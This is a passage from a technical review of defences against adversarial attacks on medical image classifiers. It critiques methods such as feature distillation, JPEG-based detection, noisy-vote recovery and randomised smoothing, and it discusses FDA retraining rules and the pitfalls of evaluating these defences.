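Xiao and colleagues trained and tested the student on two public collections, NCT-CRC-HE (the full-size tissue images from which PathMNIST comes) and a set of chest X-rays labelled for pneumonia. All attacks had a budget of 8/255. The table compares their method with ordinary training, TRADES, the fine-tuned teacher and AdaAD, the strongest earlier distillation method they tested.

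| Network | Tissue, clean | Tissue, AutoAttack | X-ray, clean | X-ray, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.7% | 44.5% | 78.2% | 29.5% |
| TRADES | 87.5% | 79.5% | 78.5% | 60.5% |
| AdaAD | 93.2% | 84.5% | 83.2% | 66.9% |
| DGHFA | 95.8% | 86.3% | 85.4% | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned teacher | 97.3% | 63.6% | 89.5% | 54.5% |

The paper's headline gains in robust accuracy, 2.3 points on tissue and 1.7 on X-rays, match the average improvement over AdaAD across four attacks (FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack). The student also beat ordinary training on clean images, but it had the advantage of learning from a large teacher. The comparison doesn't include a student distilled from the same teacher without any defence, so it doesn't show how much the defence reduces clean accuracy. The student scored 1.5 points below the fine-tuned teacher on tissue and 4.1 points below it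 on X-rays.

The gains come from the whole method, and alignment may account for only a small part of them. Xiao and colleagues tested the components separately on the tissue images. They report that gradient matching helped significantly and that adding the weighting and alignment improved robustness further. The method's lead is also smaller against newer methods. In their reply to the reviewers, they gave a robust accuracy of 85.5% on tissue for a method published in 2024, only 0.8 points below their own. They said they would add this result to the table, but the published table doesn't include it.

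A more serious reason for doubt is that Xiao and colleagues' undefended networks scored surprisingly well. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the network with ordinary training still classified 44.5% of tissue images correctly, and the fine-tuned teacher 63.6%. Mouton and colleagues' ordinary network fell to about 0% on PathMNIST at half that budget. Larger images are generally easier to attack, so the full-size network should have done no better. Most likely, something weakened the attacks in Xiao and colleagues' tests. If so, the other robust accuracies in the table are also too high, and differences of about two points between methods are poor evidence for ranking them.

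The known faults of the tissue collection are another limitation, because a network with perfectly aligned features could still rely on the colour of the stain.

### Two earlier designs that change the network

In 2019, two groups tried to make features stable by adding modules to the network. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) classifies such methods as "feature enhancement".

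Asgari Taghanaki, Abhishek and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations*, compare the features at each position with a set of learned reference points, or centres. Each centre cₖ gives a response

φₖ = exp(−βₖ D(f, cₖ))

where f is the list of features at that position, D is a learned measure of distance, and βₖ sets how quickly the response fades. Far from a centre the curve is almost flat, so a small shift in f hardly changes the response. On 200 chest X-rays, a network with this module had an accuracy of 65% under a five-step BIM attack, compared with 0% for the original network. Clean accuracy was 74% for both. Always giving the more common answer would have been right 53.5% of the time.

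A flat curve also leaves an attacker without a gradient to follow, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues ran several checks for this, including an attack on handwritten digits that needs no gradients. Accuracy was 71% under that attack and 64% under the strongest gradient attack, which is reassuring, but they did not report the same check for the X-rays. The module also passes on the original features alongside the new ones, so an attacker can still exploit the original ones.

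*Non-Local Context Encoder* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2019) adds a module to segmentation networks, which outline an organ or lesion pixel by pixel. The module adds to each feature a weighted average of the features at all other positions, with the largest weights on the most similar ones. It then rescales whole feature maps according to a summary of the image. Noise at one pixel should fade when the network averages it with related pixels, and the shape of one lung gives information about the other. Networks with the module outperformed other designs under iterative FGSM attacks on chest X-rays and skin lesion images. But averaging cancels noise only when the noise varies independently from place to place, and an attacker can shift the average by pushing all the related pixels in the same direction.

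Neither paper tests an attack designed to get around its module, so their results do not show whether the defences would withstand one. Hao and colleagues describe feature enhancement as closely related to their own work but included neither design in their comparison.

### Edge and texture descriptors

Before deep learning, engineers wrote the formulas for image features by hand. A histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) divides an image into small cells and measures how strongly the edges in each cell point in each direction. Local binary patterns (LBP) describe texture by recording whether each pixel's neighbours are brighter or darker than it is. Because these features summarise many pixels coarsely, they might filter out small perturbations.

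In *FRNet*, Neha, Chaturvedi and Shafique (2024) combined HOG, LBP and two descriptors of distinctive points with the features of a convolutional network that recognises malaria in images of blood cells. They report that this reduced the impact of attacks by up to 67%. In *Adversarial Attack and Defence through Adversarial Training and Feature Fusion* (Lal and colleagues, 2021), a similar combination for diabetic retinopathy reached 99.9% accuracy on images attacked with FGSM and DeepFool. That system also used adversarial training, so its accuracy may not be due to the descriptors.

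Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, tested HOG on its own. They used a VGG16 network to attack CIFAR-10 pictures, then gave the altered pictures to simple classifiers that used only HOG features. At 4/255, the classifiers lost between 16.6% and 59.1% of their original accuracy, even though the attacks were not designed to affect HOG.

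Much of that loss may have come from the classifiers no longer recognising pictures they had memorised, because Hsain and colleagues apparently measured accuracy on pictures used in training. In one setting, their most flexible classifier scored 74.3% on clean training pictures and 31.0% on attacked ones, but it scored only 33.4% on clean pictures it had not seen. A linear classifier gives better evidence, since it scored nearly the same on familiar and unfamiliar clean pictures (42.0% and 41.3%). Its accuracy fell to 27.4% under attack, so the attack does change HOG features.

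Attacks can change even coarse descriptors, because these still depend on small differences between pixels. If two neighbouring pixels are almost equally bright, changing one by a single brightness step can reverse their order and alter an LBP code. HOG usually rescales edge strengths within each neighbourhood, so faint edges created by an attack can have a large effect in a smooth region. Many medical scans have large smooth regions, but we can't tell from the CIFAR-10 experiment how much this matters for them. Hsain and colleagues also cite a study of orthopaedic disease in which attacks directly targeting HOG-based classifiers did substantial damage.

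Another problem with combining descriptors and learned features is that the fragile features are still in the network. A combined network trained only on clean images could rely mainly on these features and give the descriptors little weight, because the learned features predict the diagnosis better. The most accurate classifier in the model of Tsipras and colleagues also relies mainly on fragile features. Limiting the weight on the learned features would force the network to use the descriptors, but would probably reduce its accuracy on clean images somewhat.

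## The case for leaving the diagnostic network unchanged

Adversarial training, feature rewards and alignment all change a network's weights, which can introduce new mistakes. A manufacturer may have tested the original network on thousands of patients, but those results don't apply to the changed network. Some researchers would therefore leave a validated network unchanged and limit how much an attacker can change its features. They either process each image before the network receives it or combine the network's predictions for many altered copies of it.

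Xu, Zhang and Zhang (2021) add in *MedRDF* that labelled scans for adversarial training are scarce, and that retraining a network already in use online is slow and laborious. A hospital that buys diagnoses as an online service can't retrain the network at all, because it has no access to the weights.

### The regulatory burden of retraining

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. Many devices reach the market through a 510(k), a notification in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) gives non-binding advice on when an update needs a new 510(k). The main test is whether the change could significantly improve or reduce the device's safety or effectiveness.

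Retraining would probably meet that test. In one of the FDA's examples, an improved algorithm for detecting life-threatening heart rhythms needs a new 510(k) because it changes how many cases the device catches and how many false alarms it raises. Adversarial training can change both in a diagnostic network.

The FDA usually doesn't require a new 510(k) for changes that strengthen cybersecurity and have no other effect on the device, such as encryption or an extra passcode. This seems to favour external defences, although many of them have other effects. Compressing a scan can change its diagnosis, and a detector withholds some diagnoses. In one FDA example, a laboratory analyser needs a new 510(k) when an update makes it automatically withhold results for specimens with invalid identification, so software that starts to reject suspicious scans might need one too.

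Retraining has also become easier to plan for. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe future changes, and how it will develop and test them, in its original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, although some modifications can still trigger one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). A manufacturer could try to include adversarial retraining in its plan. The regulatory argument for fixed weights is therefore strongest for devices already on the market without such a plan, and even for those devices, adding an external defence may require review.

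### Compressing the image

The most detailed proposal of this kind is Medical Aegis, which Yao and colleagues designed to protect a fixed ResNet-50 or VGG-16. It combines hardening with detection. The Cushion compresses each image so that an attacker has less control over the features, and the Shield then rejects images whose features still look wrong.

The Cushion is ordinary JPEG compression. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine ripples. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, usually more coarsely for fine ripples, which removes many faint patterns. A lower quality setting means coarser rounding. Yao and colleagues expect compression to help because they think non-robust features are mostly fine patterns. But Ilyas and colleagues don't define these features by fineness, so compression may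 miss some of them and damage some robust features.

Rounding also leaves an attacker without a useful gradient, because a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded values. Attackers can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They compress the image normally to compute the network's answer, but use a smooth substitute for the compression to compute the gradient. BPDA has defeated compression as a stand-alone defence, so Yao and colleagues let the attacker use BPDA in their tests.

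They repeated their stress test on retinal photographs at a budget of 4/256, with and without compression, at five depths of a ResNet-50.

| Attacker's goal and JPEG quality | Block 1 | Block 4 | Block 10 | Block 15 | Penultimate layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise, no compression | +7.1% | +31.7% | +73.4% | +210% | +481% |
| Raise, quality 90 | +0.3% | +13.5% | +25.8% | +92.3% | +199% |
| Raise, quality 70 | −0.5% | +4.6% | +5.6% | +29.9% | +53.7% |
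| Lower, no compression | −10.9% | −9.8% | −28.1% | −51.8% | −79.4% |
| Lower, quality 90 | −9.4% | −3.8% | −16.9% | −44.3% | −75.7% |
| Lower, quality 70 | −7.8% | −0.7% | −9.0% | −29.2% | −55.7% |

Compression at quality 70 cuts the largest possible rise in the penultimate layer's mean from 481% to 54%, but this overstates the protection because compression helps much less when the attacker wants to lower the features. Without compression, an attacker can multiply the mean by 5.8 or divide it by 4.9. At quality 70, the attacker can multiply it by only 1.5 but can still divide it by 2.3. Medical Aegis runs at quality 80, which the stress test doesn't include, so its protection presumably lies between the two settings in the table.

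### A detector that reads shallow features

Most earlier detectors relied on deep features, which attacks can easily change. An attack that makes those features look normal may still leave traces in the shallow ones. In a ResNet-50, the Shield uses features from blocks 1, 4, 8 and 14.

It consists of a separate small network for each diagnosis. The detector for "healthy", for example, gives a high score S to the features of real healthy images. Its training also includes images of diseased patients that PGD has altered to raise S as far as possible. Training increases

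log σ(S(x)) + log(1 − σ(S(x̂)))

where x is a real image with that diagnosis, x̂ is the altered image from another class, and σ is the sigmoid function. The first term rewards the detector for accepting x and the second for rejecting x̂. Over 25 rounds, the attack budget rises from 1/256 to 16/256. So Medical Aegis does use adversarial training, but only on the detector.

After the diagnostic network makes a diagnosis, the detector for that diagnosis accepts or rejects it. An attacker who wants a diseased retina to pass as healthy must therefore fool the diagnostic network and also give the image the shallow features of a healthy retina.

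Yao and colleagues tested the Shield against four adaptive attacks, each with 100 steps and a budget of 16/256. The first copies the features of a real image. The second, the hierarchical feature constraint (HFC), moves features towards their normal range at several depths and had defeated the earlier detectors. In the other two, the attacker knows all of the Shield's weights and attacks the diagnosis and the detector together. One of these two takes smaller steps towards the end. The table gives detection AUCs for the ResNet-50.

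| Attack | Retina, Shield alone | Retina, with compression | X-ray, Shield alone | X-ray, with compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature copying | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 1.000 |
| HFC | 0.977 | 0.999 | 0.968 | 1.000 |
| White-box | 0.906 | 0.991 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| White-box, smaller late steps | 0.925 | 0.987 | 0.927 | 1.000 |

A test on VGG-16 supports the idea of using shallow features. With compression, a detector that used only layer 3 had an AUC of 0.999 against the white-box attack, while one that used only layer 12 had an AUC of 0.419, which is worse than guessing. Compression also improved older detectors, but not enough to make them reliable. Against BIM with HFC, it raised the AUC of a detector based on Mahalanobis distance (a measure of how unusual a set of features is) from 0.007 to 0.751, but at a threshold that rejects 10% of clean images, that detector still caught only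 16% of attacks.

### Doubts about the near-perfect scores

An AUC of 1.000 against an attacker who knows every weight is surprising, especially at a budget of 16/256. That is four times the budget of the stress test, in which compressed features still moved considerably. The white-box attack may have been weak. It adds the detector's score to the diagnosis loss without a weight to balance them, so it could optimise mostly for one goal and fail at the other. BPDA also gives only an approximate gradient, and a closer imitation of JPEG might work better. Raising the budget until the defence fails would be a useful check. If the defence never failed, even when the attacker could change the image completely, the attack would be at fault.

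The description of the white-box attack is also confusing. According to the text, the attack lowers the detector's score, but a high score means that an image looks clean, so lowering it would make the attack easier to detect. This is probably a wording error, because the white-box attack damaged the Shield more than the other attacks did.

Medical Aegis did worse against a Carlini–Wagner attack that limits the total size of the change. On retinal images, adding compression lowered the ResNet-50 detector's AUC from 0.977 to 0.923. Yao and colleagues suggest that the Shield may have overfitted to the adaptive attacks used in training. Attackers could exploit this weakness without knowing anything about the defence.

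### What compression and rejection cost

Yao and colleagues say that Medical Aegis protects the network without sacrificing its diagnostic performance. On this task, JPEG compression at quality 80 lowered the VGG-16's AUC only slightly, from 0.997 on uncompressed images to 0.996. Compression at quality 70 lowered it to 0.991, and removing the last four bits of each pixel value instead lowered it to 0.968.

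But the task isn't a demanding test of fine detail. It groups every grade of diabetic retinopathy together, so poorer detection of the mildest cases might not show in the overall AUC. The only signs in those cases may be microaneurysms, small red dots that cover few pixels. The other task is recognising pneumonia, which often affects a large area of the lung.

Mammograms would be a harder test of JPEG compression. Makino and colleagues found that blurring removed information about microcalcifications that networks couldn't recover even after retraining. JPEG removes detail differently, by rounding, which the strong fine patterns of a bright speck can survive but a faint speck may not. The blurring experiment is therefore a reason to test compression on microcalcifications, but it doesn't show how large the loss would be.

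Xu and colleagues also warn that compression can erase lesions only a few pixels wide. They tested a more aggressive method called ComDefend, in which one neural network compresses the image and another rebuilds it. ComDefend avoids retraining the diagnostic network, but it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean chest X-rays from 92.6% to 82.3%.

Detectors also reject some clean scans. Yao and colleagues report detection rates at a threshold that rejects 10% of them. Suppose an attacker has altered one scan in a thousand. Out of 10,000 scans, a detector that catches every attack at this threshold flags the 10 attacked scans and 999 clean ones, so only 1% of its alarms are real. Staff would soon learn to ignore them. If a radiologist reads every scan anyway, the false alarms do little harm beyond losing the software's help on those scans. In a screening programme that relies on the software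 to clear healthy patients, the false alarms add about a thousand readings.

A stricter threshold could reduce this number, and the high AUCs suggest that the detector would still catch many attacks. Because the detector learns what each diagnosis normally looks like, it might reject clean scans that show rare forms of a disease or come from an unfamiliar machine more often than typical ones.

### A majority vote over noisy copies

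MedRDF, the method of Xu and colleagues, is designed to recover the right diagnosis instead of rejecting the scan. It makes 10,000 copies of the scan and adds different random noise to each. In the version that worked best on chest X-rays, the noise turns random pixels black or white, and a median filter then replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The unchanged network diagnoses every copy, and MedRDF returns the most common diagnosis. If a statistical test finds no significant difference between the counts for the top two diagnoses, MedRDF returns neither.

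The reasoning is that adversarial examples lie in small regions where the network is wrong, surrounded by a larger region where it is right. Adding noise to copies of the attacked image should therefore move most of them into the larger region.

Xu and colleagues tested MedRDF on chest X-rays (COVID-19, other viral pneumonia or normal) and on 28 × 28 pictures of seven kinds of skin lesion. The attack was 100 steps of PGD at 8/255.

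| Task and network | Clean, original | Clean, MedRDF | Attacked, original | Attacked, MedRDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 91.2% | 0.0% | 89.6% |
| X-ray, ResNet-50 | 92.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% | 91.2% |
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 74.1% | 69.0% | 0.0% | 64.1% |
| Skin, ResNet-50 | 73.0% | 68.7% | 0.9% | 66.4% |

The attacks in these tests apparently targeted the undefended network rather than MedRDF itself. On skin lesions, MedRDF with the ResNet-50 scored 78.5% on images attacked with seven steps of PGD, ten points more than on clean images. With stronger noise on the X-rays, its accuracy rose steadily from 77.4% on clean images to 89.4% at an attack budget of 16/255. An attack that took the noise and the vote into account shouldn't improve the defender's accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that noise disrupts attacks designed without it, a much weaker result than robustness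 to attacks on MedRDF itself.

The vote has another use that doesn't depend on attacks. Xu and colleagues turn the margin of victory into a confidence score,

RM = K(n₁ − n₂)/n

where K is the number of possible diagnoses, n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the top two, and n is the number of copies. If 8,000 of 10,000 copies indicate COVID-19 and 1,500 indicate a normal lung, RM is 3 × 6,500/10,000 = 1.95. They suggest that a doctor should re-examine any X-ray with an RM below 1. With the ResNet-50, this flagged 7.8% of clean X-rays, and the diagnosis was wrong in most of those cases (7.2% of all X-rays). It missed a further 1.4% in which the diagnosis was also wrong. Flagging 7.8% of scans is easier to justify when nearly all of them need a second look.

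Voting took 3.8 seconds per X-ray with 10,000 copies and 0.1 seconds with 100. Accuracy under attack was only about one percentage point lower with 100 copies, so a clinic could use far fewer than 10,000.

### The certified guarantee of randomised smoothing

Other defences clean the image once. Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024), in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, trained a network to remove attacks from chest X-rays, which improved accuracy under PGD by up to 16%. But Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) point out in *Denoised Smoothing* that attackers soon broke several earlier defences of this kind. A mathematical guarantee would avoid this cycle of defence and attack because it covers every attack up to a certain size, including those not yet invented.

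Randomised smoothing offers such a guarantee. Like MedRDF, it takes a vote over noisy copies, but the noise must be Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ at every pixel. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that with two possible diagnoses the winner can't change as long as the attacker's total change is smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

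Here p is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning diagnosis, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The proof considers the worst possible network that gives the winning diagnosis to a share p of the noisy copies. For any particular attack, this network has a flat boundary between the diagnoses, at right angles to the direction of the attack and at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image. An attack of length d moves all the noisy copies towards the boundary, and the share that receives the winning diagnosis falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This share stays above one half until d reaches σΦ⁻¹(p). The real network does at least as well as the worst one, so it also keeps its majority against any attack shorter than this.

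For example, suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and 99% of the copies receive the same diagnosis. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, R is 0.58. A change of this size, spread evenly over a greyscale scan of 224 × 224 pixels, alters each pixel by 0.58/224 = 0.0026, about two thirds of one brightness step. Changing every pixel by a full step gives a total of 0.88, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Doubling σ to 0.5 would cover it if just over 96% of the copies still received the same diagnosis, but the extra noise makes that agreement harder to reach.

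Nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower limit from 100,000 noisy copies, with at most a 0.1% chance that the guarantee is wrong. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 0.15 seconds for a prediction from 100 copies without a guarantee.

The guarantee covers only the stability of the diagnosis, so a network that misses the same tumour in 99% of the noisy copies also gets a radius of 0.58 for its wrong answer. MedRDF uses the voting procedure but reports no such radius. Its formal guarantee concerns the chance that random sampling gives the vote the wrong winner, not attacks.

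### Keeping the weights while adding noise

Ordinary networks usually do badly on very noisy images, which makes p small. Cohen and colleagues solved this by training the network on noisy images, but this changes its weights. Salman and colleagues kept the network fixed and put a separate denoising network in front of it. They trained the denoiser to restore the original image and to make the fixed network give the same answer as it gave for the original.

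On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 gave the correct answer with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5 for 4% of pictures without a denoiser and 33% with one. Cohen and colleagues' network, which was trained on noisy pictures, reached 52%. Accuracy on unattacked pictures was 12%, 60% and 70%, respectively. A denoiser therefore makes the guarantee usable without changing the network's weights, but retraining still gives better results on both measures.

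The method also works without access to the weights. Salman and colleagues trained a denoiser with substitute networks and reached 31%, and also applied the approach to four commercial image recognition services. A hospital could do this with a diagnostic service whose network it can't inspect, though it would have to pay for thousands of queries per scan.

These results come from everyday photographs. In a medical scan, noise with σ = 0.25 could completely hide a faint lesion, and a denoiser that has learned what scans usually look like might replace it with healthy tissue, which would make the vote stable but wrong.

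### The 2026 radiology detector

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, detect attacks by adding weak Gaussian noise (typically σ = 0.03) to a scan eight times and taking the median change in the network's output. Noise should barely affect the diagnosis of a clean scan but disrupt an attack, pushing the output back towards the original diagnosis. The detector flags a scan if the median change exceeds twice the standard deviation seen on clean scans.

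In tests of three networks on chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs with four common attacks, the detector flagged an average of 94.8% of attacked images and 3.0% of clean ones. If one scan in a thousand were attacked, about 3% of the scans it flagged would be attacked ones, which is higher than at the 10% threshold but still low.

The test favoured the detector in several ways. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska left out images that the network had already misclassified and attacks that had failed to change the diagnosis. For the ResNet on chest X-rays, the average detection rate was 99.1% with these exclusions and 86.1% without them, though some of the additional missed attacks were presumably failures that did no harm. More importantly, each attack stopped as soon as the diagnosis flipped, which left the image just across the decision boundary, where a little noise can easily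 push it back.

Their conclusion nevertheless cites "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" as a strength of the method. They ran no adaptive attack, and elsewhere they claim only that a noise-resistant attack is difficult to create. Two ways of adapting the attack look promising. One is to continue after the diagnosis flips, until the network is confident in the wrong answer. The other is to average the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, so that the resulting perturbation is more likely to survive noise.

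Attacks can succeed against much stronger noise than the radiology detector uses. Cohen and colleagues attacked their own smoothed ImageNet classifier, which used noise of σ = 0.25, with a form of PGD and changed its predictions on some images at 1.5 times the guaranteed radius. The detector's noise is about an eighth as strong. Even a majority vote with that noise and 99% agreement would have a guaranteed radius of only 0.07, which is less than a tenth of a brightness step per pixel on a 224 × 224 greyscale scan. The claim that no adaptive attack is possible is therefore unsupported and probably wrong, and the 94.8% detection rate applies only to attackers who don't adapt to the detector.

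## Whether hardening holds against attacks it was not trained on

Adversarial training usually teaches a network to resist changes that PGD finds within a fixed pixel budget. An attacker may use another search method within that budget, or make changes that the budget doesn't allow. If a network keeps the right diagnosis under every change of up to 4/255 per pixel, no search method can beat it within that budget, but it may have no protection against other changes.

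Training at 4/255 doesn't cover some changes that are very small in total. Suppose an attacker brightens only a 10 × 10 pixel patch of a 224 × 224 greyscale scan, by 20 steps per pixel. The total change, measured by the L2 norm as in randomised smoothing, is 200 steps. Changing every pixel of the scan by 4 steps gives a much larger total of 896. The patch still falls outside the training budget, because each of its pixels changes by more than 4 steps.

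Nobody can test a deep network against every permitted change to an image. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by proving robustness mathematically, but Cohen and colleagues and Salman and colleagues tested it on everyday photographs rather than medical images. For the medical defences, the only evidence of robustness is that attacks failed, and an attack can also fail because it was badly run.

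### What makes a test credible

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for such tests in 2019. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), the checklist includes adaptive attacks, several kinds of attack, and a check that each attack has converged, meaning that more steps would not make it more effective. The attack budget should also be at least as large as the one the defender claims to resist.

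An attack on a retrained network is already adaptive if it uses the new weights. Adaptive attacks take more work when the defence compresses the image or adds a detector, because the attacker has to include the compression or the detector in the calculation.

If accuracy under attack rises as the perturbation budget grows, the attack has not converged, because a larger budget permits everything that a smaller one does. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (2022), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues attacked chest X-ray networks with 25 steps of PGD and measured how often the top-ranked disease was still correct. This rose from 3.8% to 8.1% as the budget increased from 0.5/255, and they suggest that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space. Another of their results also suggests a weak attack. An attacker who has the network's weights should do at least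 as well as one who lacks them, but on a network trained on several X-ray collections, the attack computed from the network itself left 4.8% of top-ranked diseases correct, while attacks computed from other networks left 2.3–2.5%.

Ghamizi and colleagues also reviewed 16 earlier studies of attacks on chest X-ray networks. Fourteen used potentially strong attacks, such as PGD, but with very few steps and small budgets. Only two tested strong defences, and every study used a single X-ray collection. PGD did more damage to one network when Ghamizi and colleagues aimed it at diseases that rarely occur with the patient's own. The share of correct top-ranked diseases fell to 2.7%, compared with 13.8% under ordinary PGD.

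A test also needs a network that classifies the images accurately before the attack. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, report that attacks on convolutional networks succeeded 93–94% of the time whether the budget was 2/255 or 32/255. But they used networks trained on ImageNet without further training on medical images, and they counted every wrong answer after an attack as a success. Such networks would presumably get most of the images wrong even without an attack, so the similar success rates are very weak evidence that budget size doesn't matter.

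Gradient masking is the hardest problem to notice. The features are still easy to move, but the gradient no longer shows the attacker which direction to push them. JPEG compression causes masking by rounding. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found severe masking without any rounding, caused by a small convolutional network placed in front of a classifier. Some researchers put denoisers in front of a fixed diagnostic network, and these are also neural networks, so they need to be checked for masking too.

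Retraining can mask gradients as well. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review with its own testing software, cites evidence that TRADES masks them at some combinations of batch size, learning rate and penalty weight. It also cites work on defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Faulty gradients had made these defences look stronger than they were, and versions that took a majority vote collapsed under better attacks. MedRDF also takes a majority vote, so the same could happen to it.

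### AutoAttack

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that robust accuracy depends heavily on how the attacker sets up PGD. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* so that evaluators would not have to choose these settings. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is the standard test on RobustBench, a public benchmark for robust networks.

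Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, starting at 2ε. At set checkpoints, they halve the step if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and continue from the best image found. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, so masked gradients don't affect it.

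The two versions of PGD use different losses because the ordinary one can make the gradient vanish. Suppose the score for the correct diagnosis leads the other by 20. The other diagnosis then has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is small but still gives a gradient. Multiplying both scores by ten leaves every diagnosis the same but increases the lead to 200. The probability drops to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and PGD stops moving. Croce and Hein's alternative loss is

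DLR = −(l_y − maxₖ≠ᵧ lₖ) / (l₍₁₎ − l₍₃₎)

where l_y is the score of the correct class, and l₍₁₎ and l₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes the top and bottom equally, so the loss stays the same. This made a large difference for one CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. Its accuracy was 79.7% under the version of PGD with the ordinary loss and 40.2% under all four attacks.

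Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one network, and more than ten points lower for 13. One of the 13 used a module that Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues designed to make features stable. Its accuracy under attack on handwritten digits fell from the reported 64% to 0%. The module had passed its designers' own gradient-free check, but Square Attack, which also needs no gradients, reduced accuracy to 0%. Passing one gradient-free attack therefore does not show that a network will resist a stronger one. The module's reported robustness on chest X-rays deserves little trust.

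AutoAttack is weaker on many medical tasks because they have too few classes for one of its four attacks. That attack is a version of PGD with a targeted DLR loss, which needs at least four classes, and even the untargeted DLR loss needs three. For tasks with two diagnoses, researchers have to replace the attack or leave it out. FAB and Square Attack still help, but the other version of PGD uses a loss prone to vanishing gradients. The targeted DLR attack was usually the strongest of the four on CIFAR-10, so AutoAttack scores for two-class tasks, such as pneumonia versus healthy, are less reliable than those for tasks with four or more classes.

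Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) shows why passing it isn't enough. The defence, which combines predictions from an image at several resolutions, had done well against AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack cut its robust accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Errors in an attack can also make a defence look weaker than it is. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) found that an earlier report of almost no robustness relied on changes of up to 160/255, twenty times the stated budget.

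### Budgets for 12-bit and 16-bit scans

Attack budgets in steps of 1/255 suit 8-bit images, but hospitals usually store CT, MRI and X-ray images at higher bit depths. A 12-bit scan has 4,096 brightness levels and a 16-bit scan has 65,536, so the same fraction of the range covers many more levels than in an 8-bit image.

| Budget, as a share of the range | 8-bit steps | 12-bit steps | 16-bit steps |
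|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| 1/255 | 1 | 16 | 257 |
| 4/255 | 4 | 64 | 1,028 |
| 8/255 | 8 | 128 | 2,056 |

Rounding an image to whole steps erases any change smaller than half a step. Changes within the 0.0001 test budget that Hao and colleagues used on mammograms would therefore disappear in an 8-bit or 12-bit file. They could survive in a 16-bit file, though many of these hold only 12 bits of real data.

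The stage at which the attacker alters the scan also matters. A typical CT file covers about 4,096 Hounsfield units, a scale of X-ray absorption, in steps of one unit. To look at a brain, a radiologist might stretch a range of only 80 units across the whole display. A budget of 1/255 of the full range is 16 units, or a fifth of that display range, which could easily be visible. But 1/255 of the display range is only 0.3 units, which is too small to store in the original file, so an attacker could make that change only after the software had converted the scan for the network. A budget for CT is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also give the brightness range and the point of attack.

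### One pattern for many images

PGD computes a new perturbation for each image, whereas a universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network on most images, so an attacker can prepare it once and add it to every image. In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) built such patterns for skin photographs, chest X-rays and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show cross-sections of the retina. Their method goes through the training images one at a time, adds a small FGSM change for each to the pattern, and keeps the total below a size limit.

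They then retrained an Inception V3 network in five rounds. In each round they computed ten patterns against the current network, added a randomly chosen one to each image in half of the training set, and trained for five more passes through the data. After each round they built a new pattern against the retrained network and measured its fooling rate, the share of test images whose diagnosis it changed. The last column of the table gives the typical change per pixel (the root mean square), calculated from the image sizes and overall brightness they report.

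| Images | Fooling rate before | Fooling rate after | Typical change, 8-bit steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal OCT, 4 classes | 70.2% | 13.1% | 3.0 |
| Chest X-ray, 2 classes | 81.7% | 46.7% | 5.4 |
| Skin lesions, 7 classes | 92.2% | 82.1% | 6.6 |

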